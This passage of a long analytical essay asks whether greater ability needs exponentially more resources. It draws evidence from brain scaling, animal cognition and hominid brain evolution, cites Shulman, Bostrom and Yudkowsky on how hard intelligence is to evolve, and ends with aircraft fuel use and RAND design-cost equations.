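Later studies don't fully support the word "universal" in Zhang and Sejnowski's title. In *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species*, Mota, Dos Santos and colleagues (2019) compared several groups of mammals and found that white matter doesn't follow one law across all of them. The groups differ most when white matter is compared with the number of neurons instead of the amount of grey matter. In *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification*, Ventura-Antunes, Mota and Herculano-Houzel (2013) found that white matter grows as the square of the number of cortical neurons in rodents, but only as that number to the power of 1.08 in primates. A rodent with ten times as many cortical neurons as another rodent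 therefore has about 100 times as much white matter, while the same increase gives a primate about 12 times as much.

A larger brain could avoid delays by using thicker axons, which carry signals faster, but energy use rises more quickly than speed. Scientific American reports that doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but speeds up its signals by only about 40%. Suppose this rule held at every size and a brain doubled in every direction without any extra delay. Each long axon would have to carry signals twice as fast, so it would need to be about four times as wide. It would also be twice as long, so it would use around eight times as much energy and fill 32 times as much space. Energy per axon would therefore grow roughly as the cube of the distance, which is a steep power law but not an exponential.

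*The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size* notes that nerve fibres don't seem to thicken in proportion to brain size, so long-distance signals take longer in larger brains. Signals take more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's. *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons* points out that thick, well-insulated axons also take a lot of energy to maintain, even when they carry no signals.

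Larger brains also have relatively fewer long connections. In primates, the number of cortical neurons with an axon in the white matter grows as the 0.84th power of the total, so a brain with ten times as many cortical neurons has only about seven times as many of these. More of the signals stay within local clusters, which Puxeddu and colleagues found are denser and more compact in larger brains. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi told Scientific American that large brains need such specialization to cope with their connection problem, and that it isn't a sign that they are smarter.

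Shrinking the neurons would shorten all the distances, but they can't get much smaller. Neurons produce electrical pulses using ion channels, tiny molecular valves that sometimes open at random because of heat. A thick axon has so many channels that one stray opening makes no difference. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, calculated with colleagues that axons about 150 to 200 nanometres wide become impossibly noisy, because a single channel can set off a false signal. The thinnest axons in the cortex are already close to that width. Laughlin expects diminishing returns rather than a hard limit on what brains can do.

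In Herculano-Houzel's measurements, which include the white matter, a brain's energy use grows linearly with its number of neurons, up to the size of a human brain. Wiring still constrains bigger brains because it takes up more space, signals take longer to travel, and connections become sparser. These effects may reduce how much each extra neuron adds to ability.

### Which animals are smarter?

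Researchers long favoured the encephalization quotient as a measure of intelligence across species. It compares a species' brain size with the size expected for an animal of its body size. The idea is that a larger body needs more brain for routine work, such as controlling muscles and processing signals from the skin, and that only the surplus is available for thinking. The quotient is 7.5 for humans, 5.3 for bottlenose dolphins and 0.5 for oxen, which looks about right. It also explains why a cow is no smarter than a mouse, even though its brain is well over 100 times as large. But it ranks capuchin monkeys above gorillas, even though gorillas do better on cognitive tests.

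Deaner and colleagues (2007) compared measures of brain size in *Overall Brain Size, and Not Encephalization Quotient, Best Predicts Cognitive Ability across Non-Human Primates*. They used estimates of general ability from an earlier meta-analysis of laboratory experiments on about two dozen primate genera. Absolute brain size predicted these estimates best, and measures that corrected for body size did badly. Using the cortex alone worked no better than using the whole brain. This is decent evidence that larger primate brains bring some gain in ability. But the estimates mainly rank the genera. They show that gorillas outperform capuchins, but not by how much, so we can't tell from them whether ability rises linearly or logarithmically with brain size.

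For *The evolution of self-control* (2014), MacLean and colleagues gave the same two tasks to 567 animals from 36 species of mammals and birds. In one, an animal learned to take food out of the open end of an opaque cylinder, then had to do the same with a transparent cylinder without grabbing at the food through the wall. In the other, it found food several times in one container, then watched the experimenter move the food to a different one. Absolute brain volume was again the best predictor of success. Among primates, species with a more varied diet also did better, while species that live in larger groups did not, so the demands of finding food seem to matter as well.

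These scores have units, percentages of correct trials, but we can't learn much from them about the shape of the curve. No animal can score above 100%, so the measured returns to a larger brain must flatten near the top whatever intelligence is really like. The scores also cover only one ability, self-control. A honeybee, with a brain of about a milligram, can find its way through mazes about as well as some mammals, so it would rank very differently on navigation.

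Birds suggest that brain size alone does not determine intelligence. In *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, Olkowicz and colleagues (2016) counted neurons in 28 bird species. Parrots and songbirds had on average about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same weight, and large parrots and crows had at least as many forebrain neurons as some monkeys with much larger brains. This fits observations of these birds making tools and solving problems that many mammals cannot. Bird neurons also use less energy than mammal neurons, so a clever bird's brain needs little energy.

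If neurons matter more than brain size, their location may matter too. The biologists Gerhard Roth and Ursula Dicke reviewed several traits in 2005, and Roth told Scientific American that the only tight correlation with intelligence was the number of neurons in the cortex together with the speed of their activity. The elephant seems to support this. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain (*The elephant brain in numbers*, 2014), three times the human number, but 251 billion were in the cerebellum. That leaves at most about 6 billion for the cortex, where humans have 16 billion. A neuron's energy use also depends on its location. At the rates for rodents and primates, the elephant's 251 billion cerebellar neurons would need roughly 225 kilocalories a day, slightly less than the 249 that Herculano-Houzel estimates for our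 16 billion cortical neurons.

In *The human advantage* (2016), Herculano-Houzel attributes our abilities to having more cortical neurons than any other species. Whales are the main problem for this theory. She had estimated their neuron numbers from the scaling rules of other mammals. A 3.65-kilogram whale brain would have 21 billion neurons if it scaled like a rodent's and 212 billion if it scaled like a primate's, and she thought the low figure more likely. But *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen et al., 2014) estimated from tissue samples that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex alone, more than twice as many as we do. Either pilot whales are much smarter than anyone has shown, or the number of cortical neurons isn't enough to explain our abilities.

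### Bigger brains among people

Comparing people with one another avoids some of these problems, because everyone can take the same test and has the same basic kind of brain. In *Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences*, Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) pooled 88 studies, with more than 8,000 people, and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. This means that differences in volume account for about 6% of the variation in scores. Small studies can exaggerate an effect, so for *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, Nave and colleagues (2019) ran a large one with a plan fixed in advance. They used brain scans and a short reasoning test from 13,608 people in the UK Biobank, a British health study, and found a correlation of 0.19 after allowing for age, sex, height and social background.

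One standard deviation of brain volume is about a tenth of the average. With a correlation of 0.19 to 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, someone whose brain is that much larger than average would be expected to score about 3 or 4 IQ points higher. If the extra volume contains a tenth more neurons, it uses around 50 kilocalories a day, about the energy in half a banana. The IQ estimate is generous because it attributes the whole correlation to brain size, when good childhood nutrition, for example, could increase both brain volume and test scores.

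People with brains of the same size can differ a great deal in intelligence, perhaps partly because of how well their brains are connected. Scientific American describes a 2009 study by Martijn van den Heuvel, who found that people with shorter paths between brain areas tended to have higher IQs. In the same year, Edward Bullmore and colleagues found that people with more direct communication between areas had better working memory, the ability to keep several things in mind at once. Bullmore's study had only 29 participants, so I wouldn't put much weight on it alone. But the finding makes sense given how many resources long connections use, and it suggests that the larger brains that limit these connections most lose some ability as a result.

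We can't learn from the human studies whether the returns to brain size diminish, because people's brains are too similar in size. A brain 20% larger than average would bring a 20% gain if ability were proportional to volume, and about an 18% gain on the same scale if ability followed the logarithm of volume. The correlation between size and ability is too weak for any study to detect that difference. Extrapolating from a 10% difference in size to a brain two or ten times as large doesn't help either.

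### Does ability grow as the logarithm of neurons?

Since the careful studies don't give the shape of the curve, people tend to rely on common sense about animals. Gwern lists neuron counts from the fly upwards and asks whether the animals seem to differ as much as their counts do. The table below follows his list, with Herculano-Houzel's count for the elephant, and adds the number of doublings from the fly's count to each animal's.

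| Animal | Neurons | Doublings above the fly |
|---|---|---|
| Fly | 250,000 | 0 |
| Cockroach | 1 million | 2 |
| Frog | 16 million | 6 |
| House mouse | 71 million | 8.1 |
| Star-nosed mole | 131 million | 9.0 |
| Octopus | 500 million | 11.0 |
| Cat | 760 million | 11.6 |
| Capuchin monkey | about 4 billion | 14 |
| Human | 86 billion | 18.4 |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 20.0 |

Gwern finds it hard to argue that a mouse is 284 times smarter than a fly, or that a star-nosed mole is twice as smart as a mouse. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse, but it isn't very good at catching mice. He concludes that each added neuron must have added less ability than the one before. The column of doublings matches most people's impression of these animals much better, which is why many of them think ability grows as the logarithm of the number of neurons.

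The energy needed to run a brain is proportional to its number of neurons. If each doubling of neurons adds one point of ability, each point also doubles the energy needed, so energy use grows exponentially with intelligence. The link between energy and neurons is based on measurements, but the link between neurons and ability is based on our impression that a mouse isn't 284 times smarter than a fly.

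I think that impression is weaker evidence than it seems. Like the comparison between computers and their transistors, "284 times smarter" needs a scale with a true zero. It would sound just as wrong to say that a mouse is exactly eight steps smarter than a fly. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* denies that large-brained primates can meaningfully be called "uniformly 'more intelligent'" than other mammals. That may be too strict, since a macaque can learn many things that a mouse can't. But it is a fair warning against ranking every species on one scale, especially species whose brains serve very different bodies. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* notes that elephants and whales devote more brain tissue than we do to bodily functions, which puts the elephant above us in the table.

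The logarithm also gives a strange answer near the top of the list, even among mice, macaques and people. Going from a mouse to a macaque takes about 6.5 doublings, and going from a macaque to a human takes less than 4. If every doubling added the same amount of ability, a macaque would be closer in ability to a person than to a mouse. Some people would accept that. But if language, mathematics and engineering put us much further from the macaque, the last few doublings added more ability than the earlier ones, which is a reason to doubt the logarithm.

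We can do the same calculation for other curves relating neuron count to ability. If we put the mouse at 0 and the human at 100 on a scale of ability, we can calculate where the macaque has to be for each curve to fit the neuron counts. For the power laws, I assume that a brain with no neurons has no ability.

| If running cost grows with ability as ... | the macaque must be at |
|---|---|
| a linear function | 7 |
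| the square | 25 |
| the cube | 36 |
| an exponential | 63 |

We have no test that can show which of these numbers is right. Much of what people can do comes from culture, meaning language, schooling and knowledge built up over many generations, none of which requires extra neurons in each new brain. Going by the size of their skulls, Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis* had about 76 to 90 billion neurons, as many as people have today, but they never built a city. So if we compare a macaque with an educated adult, we attribute to the extra 80 billion neurons abilities that came from thousands of years of other people's work. A fairer comparison might use a person who had grown up without culture, which would move the macaque up the scale and make exponential cost more plausible. But macaques can't learn to read or do algebra however well we teach them, and if the extra neurons provide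 the ability to absorb a culture, leaving culture out would hide most of the gain.

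## How hard was it for evolution to design smarter brains?

Designing a brain took many generations of selection, and fossils give us some idea of how quickly the designs changed.

Natural selection is a useful test of how much harder it is to design smarter brains, because its method doesn't improve. In every generation, mutation and sexual reproduction produce animals that differ slightly, and those better suited to their surroundings leave more offspring. This process was the same for worms as for apes. So if each step up in intelligence were twice as hard to design as the one before, we would expect each step to take twice as many years, or twice as many animals. The comparison isn't as simple for AI research, because the researchers' tools keep improving.

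### How fast did brains grow?

On the website Edge, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimates that the largest nervous systems on Earth doubled in mass about every 15 million years, from a fraction of a microgram half a billion years ago to several kilograms today. At this rate, half a billion years allows about 33 doublings. Catastrophes that killed the largest animals caused abrupt setbacks, often followed by faster regrowth.

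If every doubling had instead taken twice as long as the one before, and all 33 had fit into the same half billion years, the last would have taken 250 million years and the first about three weeks. Brains clearly didn't grow on that schedule. Slower exponential growth in the doubling time is harder to rule out, because Moravec gives only the average, 15 million years. If each doubling took 10% longer than the one before, the first would have taken a little over 2 million years and the last about 47 million, with the same average.

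Brain mass is an imperfect measure of intelligence. The largest brains today belong to whales and elephants, partly because their bodies are so large. But if ability grows as the logarithm of brain size, each equal step in ability took evolution about the same time. Design time would then grow linearly with ability, while the resources needed to run a brain would grow exponentially. If ability grows faster than the logarithm, each million years of evolution added more ability than the last.

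Brains grew much faster in hominids, meaning humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* puts the earliest hominid brains at around 350 millilitres and those of *Homo sapiens* in the late Paleolithic at an average of 1,499, a fourfold increase in about seven million years. Most of that growth came in the last three million years, when brain volume roughly tripled. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives 450 millilitres for *Australopithecus*, about the same as a great ape, and 1,350 to 1,500 for modern humans and Neanderthals. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined 14 earlier studies into one series of 233 fossils. His fitted trend implies that brain size doubled every 1.7 million years, about nine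 times as fast as Moravec's rate.

If the steps were getting harder, the growth should have slowed. Gingerich found a standstill from 3.2 to 2 million years ago, growth for the next half a million years, a second standstill until about 700,000 years ago, and then growth until near the end of the last ice age. The second standstill was shorter than the first, but two standstills are too few to show a trend.

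Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analysed 285 skulls, allowing for body mass and for uncertainty about the family tree. They found that brains grew gradually within each species rather than in bursts, and faster in the later species. Neither study shows the long slowdown we would expect if smarter brains became exponentially harder to design.

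*Evolution may have capped human brain size to balance energy costs* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports a study by Jeffrey Stibel which found that human brain growth slowed about 300,000 years ago, and human brains have shrunk slightly since the ice age. Stibel attributes this to energy and climate, since a large brain also produces a lot of heat. Energy use and heat come from running a brain rather than designing one, so even this slowdown isn't good evidence that better designs had become harder to find.

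### From years to trials

The number of trials, counting one for every member of every generation, measures design effort better than years do, because a mouse-like animal can go through 25 generations in the time a hominid takes for one. Three million years at 25 years per generation is 120,000 generations. Hominid brains tripled in that time, which is about 1.6 doublings, so each doubling took about 76,000 generations.

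The table compares this with a small mammal whose brain doubles at Moravec's rate. The small mammal's generation time and both population sizes are assumptions. The hominid population of 500,000 comes from an example by Yudkowsky. Shulman and Bostrom say in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that there were fewer than 10 million people before agriculture.

| | Small mammal | Hominid |
|---|---|---|
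| Years for brain size to double | 15 million | 1.9 million |
| Years per generation | 1 | 25 |
| Generations per doubling | 15 million | 76,000 |
| Population | 10 million | 500,000 |
| Trials per doubling | 150 trillion | 38 billion |

The hominid doubling took about 1/4,000 as many trials as the small-mammal doubling. A factor of 20 comes from the guesses about population, but the other factor of about 200 comes from the number of generations, because hominid generations were 25 times as long and the doubling took an eighth as many years. Counting every birth as a trial would probably widen the gap, because small mammals have many more young that die before they can breed.

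Hominid brains were not necessarily 4,000 times easier to design, because a shortage of trials may not have been what limited their growth. Gingerich calculates that brain size typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, about the same as for other traits in living animals. Most of these changes cancelled out, so the net change over the whole 3.2 million years averaged only about 0.0001 standard deviations per generation. If every generation had moved 0.15 in the same direction, the total increase of about 13 standard deviations would have taken fewer than 90 generations, or about 2,200 years. No population could keep that up, since it would run out of useful genetic variation, but difficulty in finding ways to make brains bigger was evidently not why the increase took millions of years.

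Making brains better takes new mutations, which have to spread. Yudkowsky gives the standard formulas for how likely this is and how long it takes. A new mutation that raises its bearer's expected number of offspring by a fraction *s* has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population. If it does, it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations in a population of *N*. With an advantage of 3% and a population of 500,000, the mutation has about a 6% chance of spreading and would take about 875 generations. That is 875 years for an animal that breeds at one year old, but almost 22,000 years for a hominid.

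A larger population produces more mutations, but doesn't make each one spread faster. With 10 million animals, the same mutation needs 1,075 generations. This slows improvements that depend on one another, because if mutation B only helps animals that already have mutation A, selection can't favour B much until A is common. There was only time for about 137 such steps in a row in the 120,000 generations, although any number of independent improvements could spread at the same time. Yudkowsky thinks this is why a human brain still looks so much like a scaled-up chimpanzee brain.

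Evolution has involved a vast number of trials. Shulman and Bostrom cite estimates that 10^19 insects are alive today and that 10^30 to 10^40 creatures have ever lived. On the assumptions in the table, tripling the hominid brain took 60 billion trials, well under a millionth of the number of insects alive today.

Shulman and Bostrom also estimate how much computation it would take to simulate this history. They assume that all the world's animals had 10^25 neurons between them for a billion years. With a very simple model that needs 1,000 operations per second for each neuron, a computer would have to do 10^37 operations per second to simulate all of it in one year. The fastest supercomputer of the time did 10^16. But most of that selection had nothing to do with intelligence. Animals also evolved better immune systems, for example, and kept producing mutations that had always been fatal.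 Shulman and Bostrom think that a designer who avoided such waste might need 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude less computation, and they see no way to tell which. So the total amount of work evolution did is weak evidence of the minimum needed. How that amount changed from step to step is more informative.

### Bigger brains slow down their own redesign

Hominids had so few generations partly because large brains take a long time to grow. In *Maternal investment, life histories, and the costs of brain growth in mammals*, Barton and Capellini (2011) compared 128 mammal species. Allowing for body size, species with larger brains at birth had longer pregnancies, and species whose brains grew more after birth nursed their young for longer.

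Large-brained mammals also start breeding later and live longer. Barton and Capellini's analysis suggests that this slower life is mostly a consequence of having to build the brain, rather than of clever animals being better at surviving. Once they accounted for the length of pregnancy and nursing, brain size was no longer significantly related to either age at first breeding or lifespan.

If a larger brain lengthens a generation from 20 years to 25, a million years contains 40,000 generations instead of 50,000, and an improvement that needs a fixed number of generations to spread takes 25% longer. Evolution could therefore take more years to improve brains only because each design takes longer to test, even if the next design is no harder to produce.

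Large brains can also reduce the number of young. *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds* summarizes Karin Isler and Carel van Schaik's "expensive brain" hypothesis, which holds that a species that invests in a large brain has less left for growth or reproduction. Barton and Capellini found no separate link between brain growth and litter size, so they think the apparent trade-off results from the longer pregnancies and nursing. In either case, a mother whose young grow slowly has fewer chances to produce a better-designed one.

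Species with larger brains breed more slowly, and above some brain size they breed too slowly to replace their dead. Isler and van Schaik call this limit the gray ceiling. They put it at about 700 millilitres for an ape, according to *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi*, because above that size the young need more calories than a mother can provide alone. Human brains are twice as large. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* argues that hominids got past the limit because other members of the group started helping to feed and look after children, before hominid brains grew. This help would explain why women have babies at shorter intervals than chimpanzees do, despite their children's long childhoods, as reported in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*.

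Longer childhoods also require longer lives. The economist Arthur Robson, quoted by Econlib, argues that if hominids had died as young as chimpanzees do, parents could never have recouped what hunter-gatherers invest in their children. A better brain design could therefore fail to spread because the animals died too soon to benefit from it.

Isler and van Schaik, in *How Humans Evolved Large Brains*, suggest that this may hold for primates generally. If being clever is useful to almost every species, then primates may differ in brain size mainly because some are better able to avoid the drawbacks of a large brain. The size of a species' brain would then be evidence of what it had the resources to build and run, and much weaker evidence of how hard the brain was to design.

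### What made hominid brains grow?

Yudkowsky draws a different lesson from the same growth. An animal can spend its energy on any organ. If a little more energy brought more offspring when spent on the immune system than on the brain, selection would shift energy to the immune system until the two returns were about equal. A mutation might improve the brain's wiring so that it does the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If extra thinking were worth little, the brain should then shrink and the animal should save the energy. Hominid brains grew instead, so extra brain must have become more valuable to hominids, even though they already had more of it than their ancestors.

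Economists call this the Jevons paradox. When lamps become more efficient, for example, people may buy so much more light that they spend more on lighting. In *New report*, Yudkowsky says that better wiring presumably caused the brain's growth. He doesn't think the growth shows how much intelligence a larger brain provides, and he expects that most of the difference between us and *Australopithecus* lies in how the brain works rather than in its size. But he concludes that evolution didn't need a hundredfold increase in hardware to get from *Australopithecus* to us.

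That conclusion is right, but the resources needed to run a brain could still grow exponentially with its ability. If each step in ability requires doubling the brain's size, a brain three or four times as large is about two steps up. The gap between *Australopithecus* and modern humans may be larger than that, but better wiring could explain the rest. We can't tell how many steps apart they are because we have no scale for measuring them.

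The Jevons paradox also applies if electricity becomes cheaper and the lamps stay the same, as Yudkowsky himself notes. A second possible explanation for the growth of hominid brains is therefore that food became easier to get. *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons* argues that great apes can't sustain more neurons because raw food provides few calories and the time they can spend feeding each day is limited. *Homo* probably escaped this limit. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* lists several ways it might have done so, including meat, seafood, cooking, a smaller gut and walking on two legs, which takes less energy. If a better diet was the main cause, hominids needed few new designs, and the growth of their brains is mostly evidence about energy.

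Hominids with small brains are some evidence for this view. *Homo floresiensis*, on the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain of about 430 millilitres and made sophisticated tools less than 100,000 years ago. *Homo naledi*, in southern Africa, had a brain of 465 to 610 millilitres and lived at the same time as Neanderthals. A larger brain evidently wasn't a net advantage everywhere.

A third possibility is that selection for intelligence became stronger. The more hominids did with their brains, the more their success depended on having a better one, whereas among scorpions armour matters more. If selection became much stronger, brains could have grown quickly even as improvements became harder to find. Yudkowsky accepts that selection probably became stronger, but argues that brains still couldn't have grown so quickly if the difficulty had risen steeply.

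Yudkowsky's reason comes from the formulas for how mutations spread. Suppose improvements became so hard to find that the typical advantage of a new mutation fell from 3% to 0.003%. Its chance of spreading would fall from 6% to 0.006%, and it would need about 875,000 generations to spread through a population of 500,000, seven times as many as hominids had. Evolution would have practically stopped. This is the best argument I know of against steeply diminishing returns in hominid evolution, but Yudkowsky points out one gap in it. The formulas measure a mutation's advantage in offspring, not in intelligence. If hominids strongly preferred slightly cleverer mates, tiny gains in intelligence could have brought large gains in offspring, and the returns in intelligence could have fallen a long way without stopping evolution.

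Culture may have been a one-time gain. Püschel and colleagues think the acceleration they found fits a feedback loop in which larger brains made culture, technology or language more useful, and vice versa. But a species can acquire its first language only once. Yudkowsky considers the reply that we may be only 1% of the way past this threshold, since people still can't copy a skill directly from one brain to another. He also considers the counterargument that going from no shared knowledge to a little may matter more than everything after it, and he leaves the question open. If the gain was mostly one-time, we shouldn't expect the next tripling of brain size to bring as much as the last.

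Finally, hominids inherited neurons, a cortex, and good eyes and hands, which had already taken earlier trials to evolve. Yudkowsky compares human intelligence to the icing on a cake that chimpanzees also have. On this view, the 60 billion trials cover only what hominids added, and leave out the earlier trials that produced what they share with chimpanzees.

These explanations can all be partly true. Inherited groundwork and a better diet would make the last stretch look easy even if brain design doesn't get easier. Stronger selection would mean that stretch took more work than the number of generations suggests. None of these explanations requires design difficulty to have risen exponentially, and the fixation formulas make a steep rise unlikely.

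### Could Earth just have been lucky?

Another problem with using our own history as evidence is that anyone who asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve lives on a planet where it did. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces human-level intelligence. The inhabitants of such a planet would still look back on an unbroken line of successful ancestors, as we do.

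If only one planet in a million gets past some early step, the expected number of trials needed to evolve intelligence is a million times the number that took place on Earth, because trials on the planets where evolution failed also count.

Even the time each step took can mislead us about how hard it was. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an example from the economist Robin Hanson, in which many people each have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about those who succeed. Some of the locks would take 10 or 100 hours on average, but the people who succeed spend about the same time on each hard lock, 0.2 or 0.3 hours. This would be true even of a lock that normally takes a million years. Likewise, two steps in evolution could have taken about the same time even if one was vastly harder than the other.

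But a lucky history would leave evidence in its timing. In the lock example, the time left over at the end is about as long as the typical gap between hard locks. Earth has existed for about 4.5 billion years and should stay habitable for about another billion. Only five or six gaps of a billion years fit into that period, so there are unlikely to have been many more hard steps than that. Hanson calculates that with seven hard steps, only 21% of planets where intelligence evolves would have produced it as early as Earth did. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has happened in the six million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees. Yudkowsky thinks the time from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* is too short for even one to be plausible. A selection effect could therefore hide an extremely lucky origin of the nervous system, but it can't easily explain brain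 growth spread over more than a hundred thousand generations.

Animals outside our ancestry provide better evidence, since our existence didn't require them to be clever. Our last common ancestor with the octopus was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses, crows and elephants all evolved complex learning and tool use separately from us. So evolving these abilities from a primitive nervous system can't be extraordinarily hard. In slides on the same problem, Shulman lists three remaining possibilities: human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve, there may be a hard step between crows and humans, or the ancestral worm may, by luck, have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend.

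How we should weigh these possibilities depends on an unsettled dispute about probability. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were an observer chosen at random from all observers, and your conclusion depends mostly on the evidence from timing and other animals. Under the self-indication assumption, you also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. You then conclude that intelligence is fairly easy to evolve, almost regardless of the evidence, because a universe where it evolves easily contains many more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom admit that some people will object to settling a question about biology this way.

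Yudkowsky argues that if the last stretch was easy for evolution, it should be easy for engineers too, because they can plan ahead and natural selection can't. For example, evolution has produced freely rotating wheels only a handful of times, since a partly finished wheel is rarely of any use to an animal. He would be astonished if engineers took eighty years to build an AI as capable as *Homo erectus* and then another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*, since most of the evolutionary work was done before *Homo erectus* appeared. His argument assumes that engineers go through the stages in roughly the same order as evolution did. AI developers have since built systems that write essays and computer programs without first matching the abilities of a mouse, so the part that was short for evolution isn't necessarily short for them.

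## What do aircraft show about the cost of better performance?

Evolution produced flight before engineers did. Aircraft are also much easier to measure than brains. We can measure their speed, weight and range in ordinary units, fuel bills show the running cost, and manufacturers record the hours their engineers work. So we can check fairly directly whether better performance gets exponentially more expensive.

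Aircraft have a production cost that AI models almost entirely lack, because each aircraft has to be built. *Cost Considerations* (Raj, 2024), a set of lecture slides for student aircraft designers at Virginia Tech, attributes about 20% of an aircraft program's lifetime cost to development, 30% to production and 50% to operation.

### How fuel use rises with speed

A plane has to push air out of its way. If it flies twice as fast, it meets twice as much air each second and has to push that air aside twice as fast, so it needs four times the force. The usual formula for drag, the force of air resistance, is

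*D* = ½ · *ρ* · *C* · *A* · *v*²

where *ρ* is the density of the air, *C* is a number that depends on the plane's shape, *A* is its area and *v* is its speed. Power is force times speed, so it grows as *v*³. Flying twice as fast takes eight times the power for half as long, which means four times as much fuel for each kilometre if the engines are equally efficient.

So fuel use per kilometre grows with the square of speed, and fuel use per hour grows with the cube. Neither relationship is exponential. Going from 100 to 200 km/h quadruples the fuel used per kilometre, but going from 800 to 900 km/h raises it by 27%.

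The formula leaves out a second kind of drag, which a wing causes by pushing air downwards to hold the plane up. A faster plane meets more air each second and can push it down more gently, so this drag is inversely proportional to the square of speed. A plane uses the least fuel per kilometre at the speed where the two kinds of drag are equal. Suppose each is 1 unit at that speed, for a total of 2. At twice the speed, the total is 4 + 1/4, or about 2.1 times as much. Doubling the speed again gives 16 + 1/16, which is another 3.8 times. Total drag grows roughly as the square of speed only well above the most economical speed, and below that speed flying faster saves fuel.

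### Altitude and the sound barrier

Drag also depends on the density of the air, and at 12 kilometres up the air is only about a quarter as dense as at sea level. A plane flying there at twice its sea-level speed has the same drag and lift as at sea level, so it uses no more fuel per kilometre and needs only twice the power.

Flying at high altitude took a lot of design work. Ordinary piston engines lose power in thin air, so engineers developed superchargers and then jet engines. They also developed pressurized cabins. These better designs changed the relation between speed and running cost, much as better chess programs gained rating points while using less computing power.

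The sound barrier changes the relation in the other direction. Air normally starts to move aside before a plane arrives, because pressure waves travel ahead of the plane at the speed of sound, about 1,060 km/h at cruising altitude. As the plane approaches that speed, the air piles up into shock waves and *C* rises steeply. Beyond the barrier, *C* falls again but stays higher than it was before the rise. Extrapolating from slow planes would therefore have underestimated the cost of supersonic flight, while using only the steep part of the curve would have made it seem impossible.

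Concorde, the supersonic airliner that carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, cruised at just over twice the speed of sound, about 2.4 times as fast as a Boeing 747. If both had flown in the same air with the same shape and weight per seat, Concorde would have used nearly six times as much fuel per seat under the square law. It used about four times as much. Flying higher, in thinner air, and having engines that were very efficient at that speed reduced its fuel use. But it supported only about 7 kilograms of weight for each kilogram of drag, compared with about 17 for the 747, and it weighed nearly twice as much per seat, both of which increased its fuel use. Four times the fuel for 2.4 times the speed corresponds to a power law with an exponent of about 1.6, though two planes are too few to establish a curve.

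### What a faster plane costs to design

The best evidence on design cost comes from RAND, a research institute that has long worked for the US Air Force. *Parametric Equations for Estimating Aircraft Airframe Costs* (Large, Campbell and Cates, 1976) found that weight and speed explained differences in cost better than any other objective measure. *Aircraft Airframe Cost Estimating Relationships* (Hess and Romanoff, 1987) fitted new equations to 34 military aircraft that first flew between 1948 and 1978. It calls these equations "exponential" because weight and speed have exponents, but they are power laws in the terms defined earlier.

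RAND's cost model, DAPCA IV, consists of equations of this kind. AeroSandbox, an open-source software library for aircraft design, includes a version from a standard textbook, which gives the number of engineering hours as

*H* = 5.18 · *W*^0.777 · *V*^0.894 · *Q*^0.163

where *W* is the plane's empty weight in kilograms, *V* is its top speed in km/h and *Q* is the number of planes built. The number of planes matters little because most of this work happens only once. Doubling production adds just 12% to the hours.

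For 200 planes that weigh 10 tonnes each, the formula gives about 7.6 million hours if their top speed is 1,000 km/h, 14.1 million if it is 2,000 km/h, and 26.2 million if it is 4,000 km/h. If hours grew exponentially with speed and matched the first two figures, the third would be about 49 million. The other costs in the model follow the same pattern.

| Cost | Exponent of weight | Exponent of speed | Effect of doubling speed |
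|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering hours | 0.777 | 0.894 | × 1.86 |
| Mock-ups and test parts | 0.630 | 1.3 | × 2.46 |
| Flight tests | 0.325 | 0.822 | × 1.77 |
| Manufacturing hours | 0.820 | 0.484 | × 1.40 |
| Materials | 0.921 | 0.621 | × 1.54 |

On these figures, a plane that flies twice as fast takes slightly less than twice the engineering work to design, but it can burn four times as much fuel per kilometre in air of the same density.

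The exponents may be misleading for several reasons. RAND's researchers chose the form of the equation before fitting it, so a good fit doesn't rule out an exponential over the same range of speeds. The faster planes often came later, and their designers had learned from earlier planes, so speed might have taken more work with technology held fixed. The formula also assumes an aluminium plane. At very high speeds the air heats the skin so much that designers may need titanium, for which Raj suggests multiplying the hours by 1.1 to 1.8. If doubling the speed meant switching to titanium, it would take 2.0 to 3.3 times the work.

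The equations work better for some kinds of aircraft than for others. In a companion note on eight bombers and transports, Hess and Romanoff couldn't find an acceptable equation for any part of the cost. They did calculate that engineering made up 21% of the cost of a run of 25 of these airframes but only 13% for a run of 200, because more planes shared the same design work.

Cost equations also reflect what a particular kind of organisation spends, which may be far more than the task requires. CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law* reports that NASA entered the performance of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket into its standard cost model. The model predicted a development cost of nearly $4 billion, or $1.7 billion under more commercial management. SpaceX had spent about $400 million on the Falcon 9 and an earlier, smaller rocket combined.

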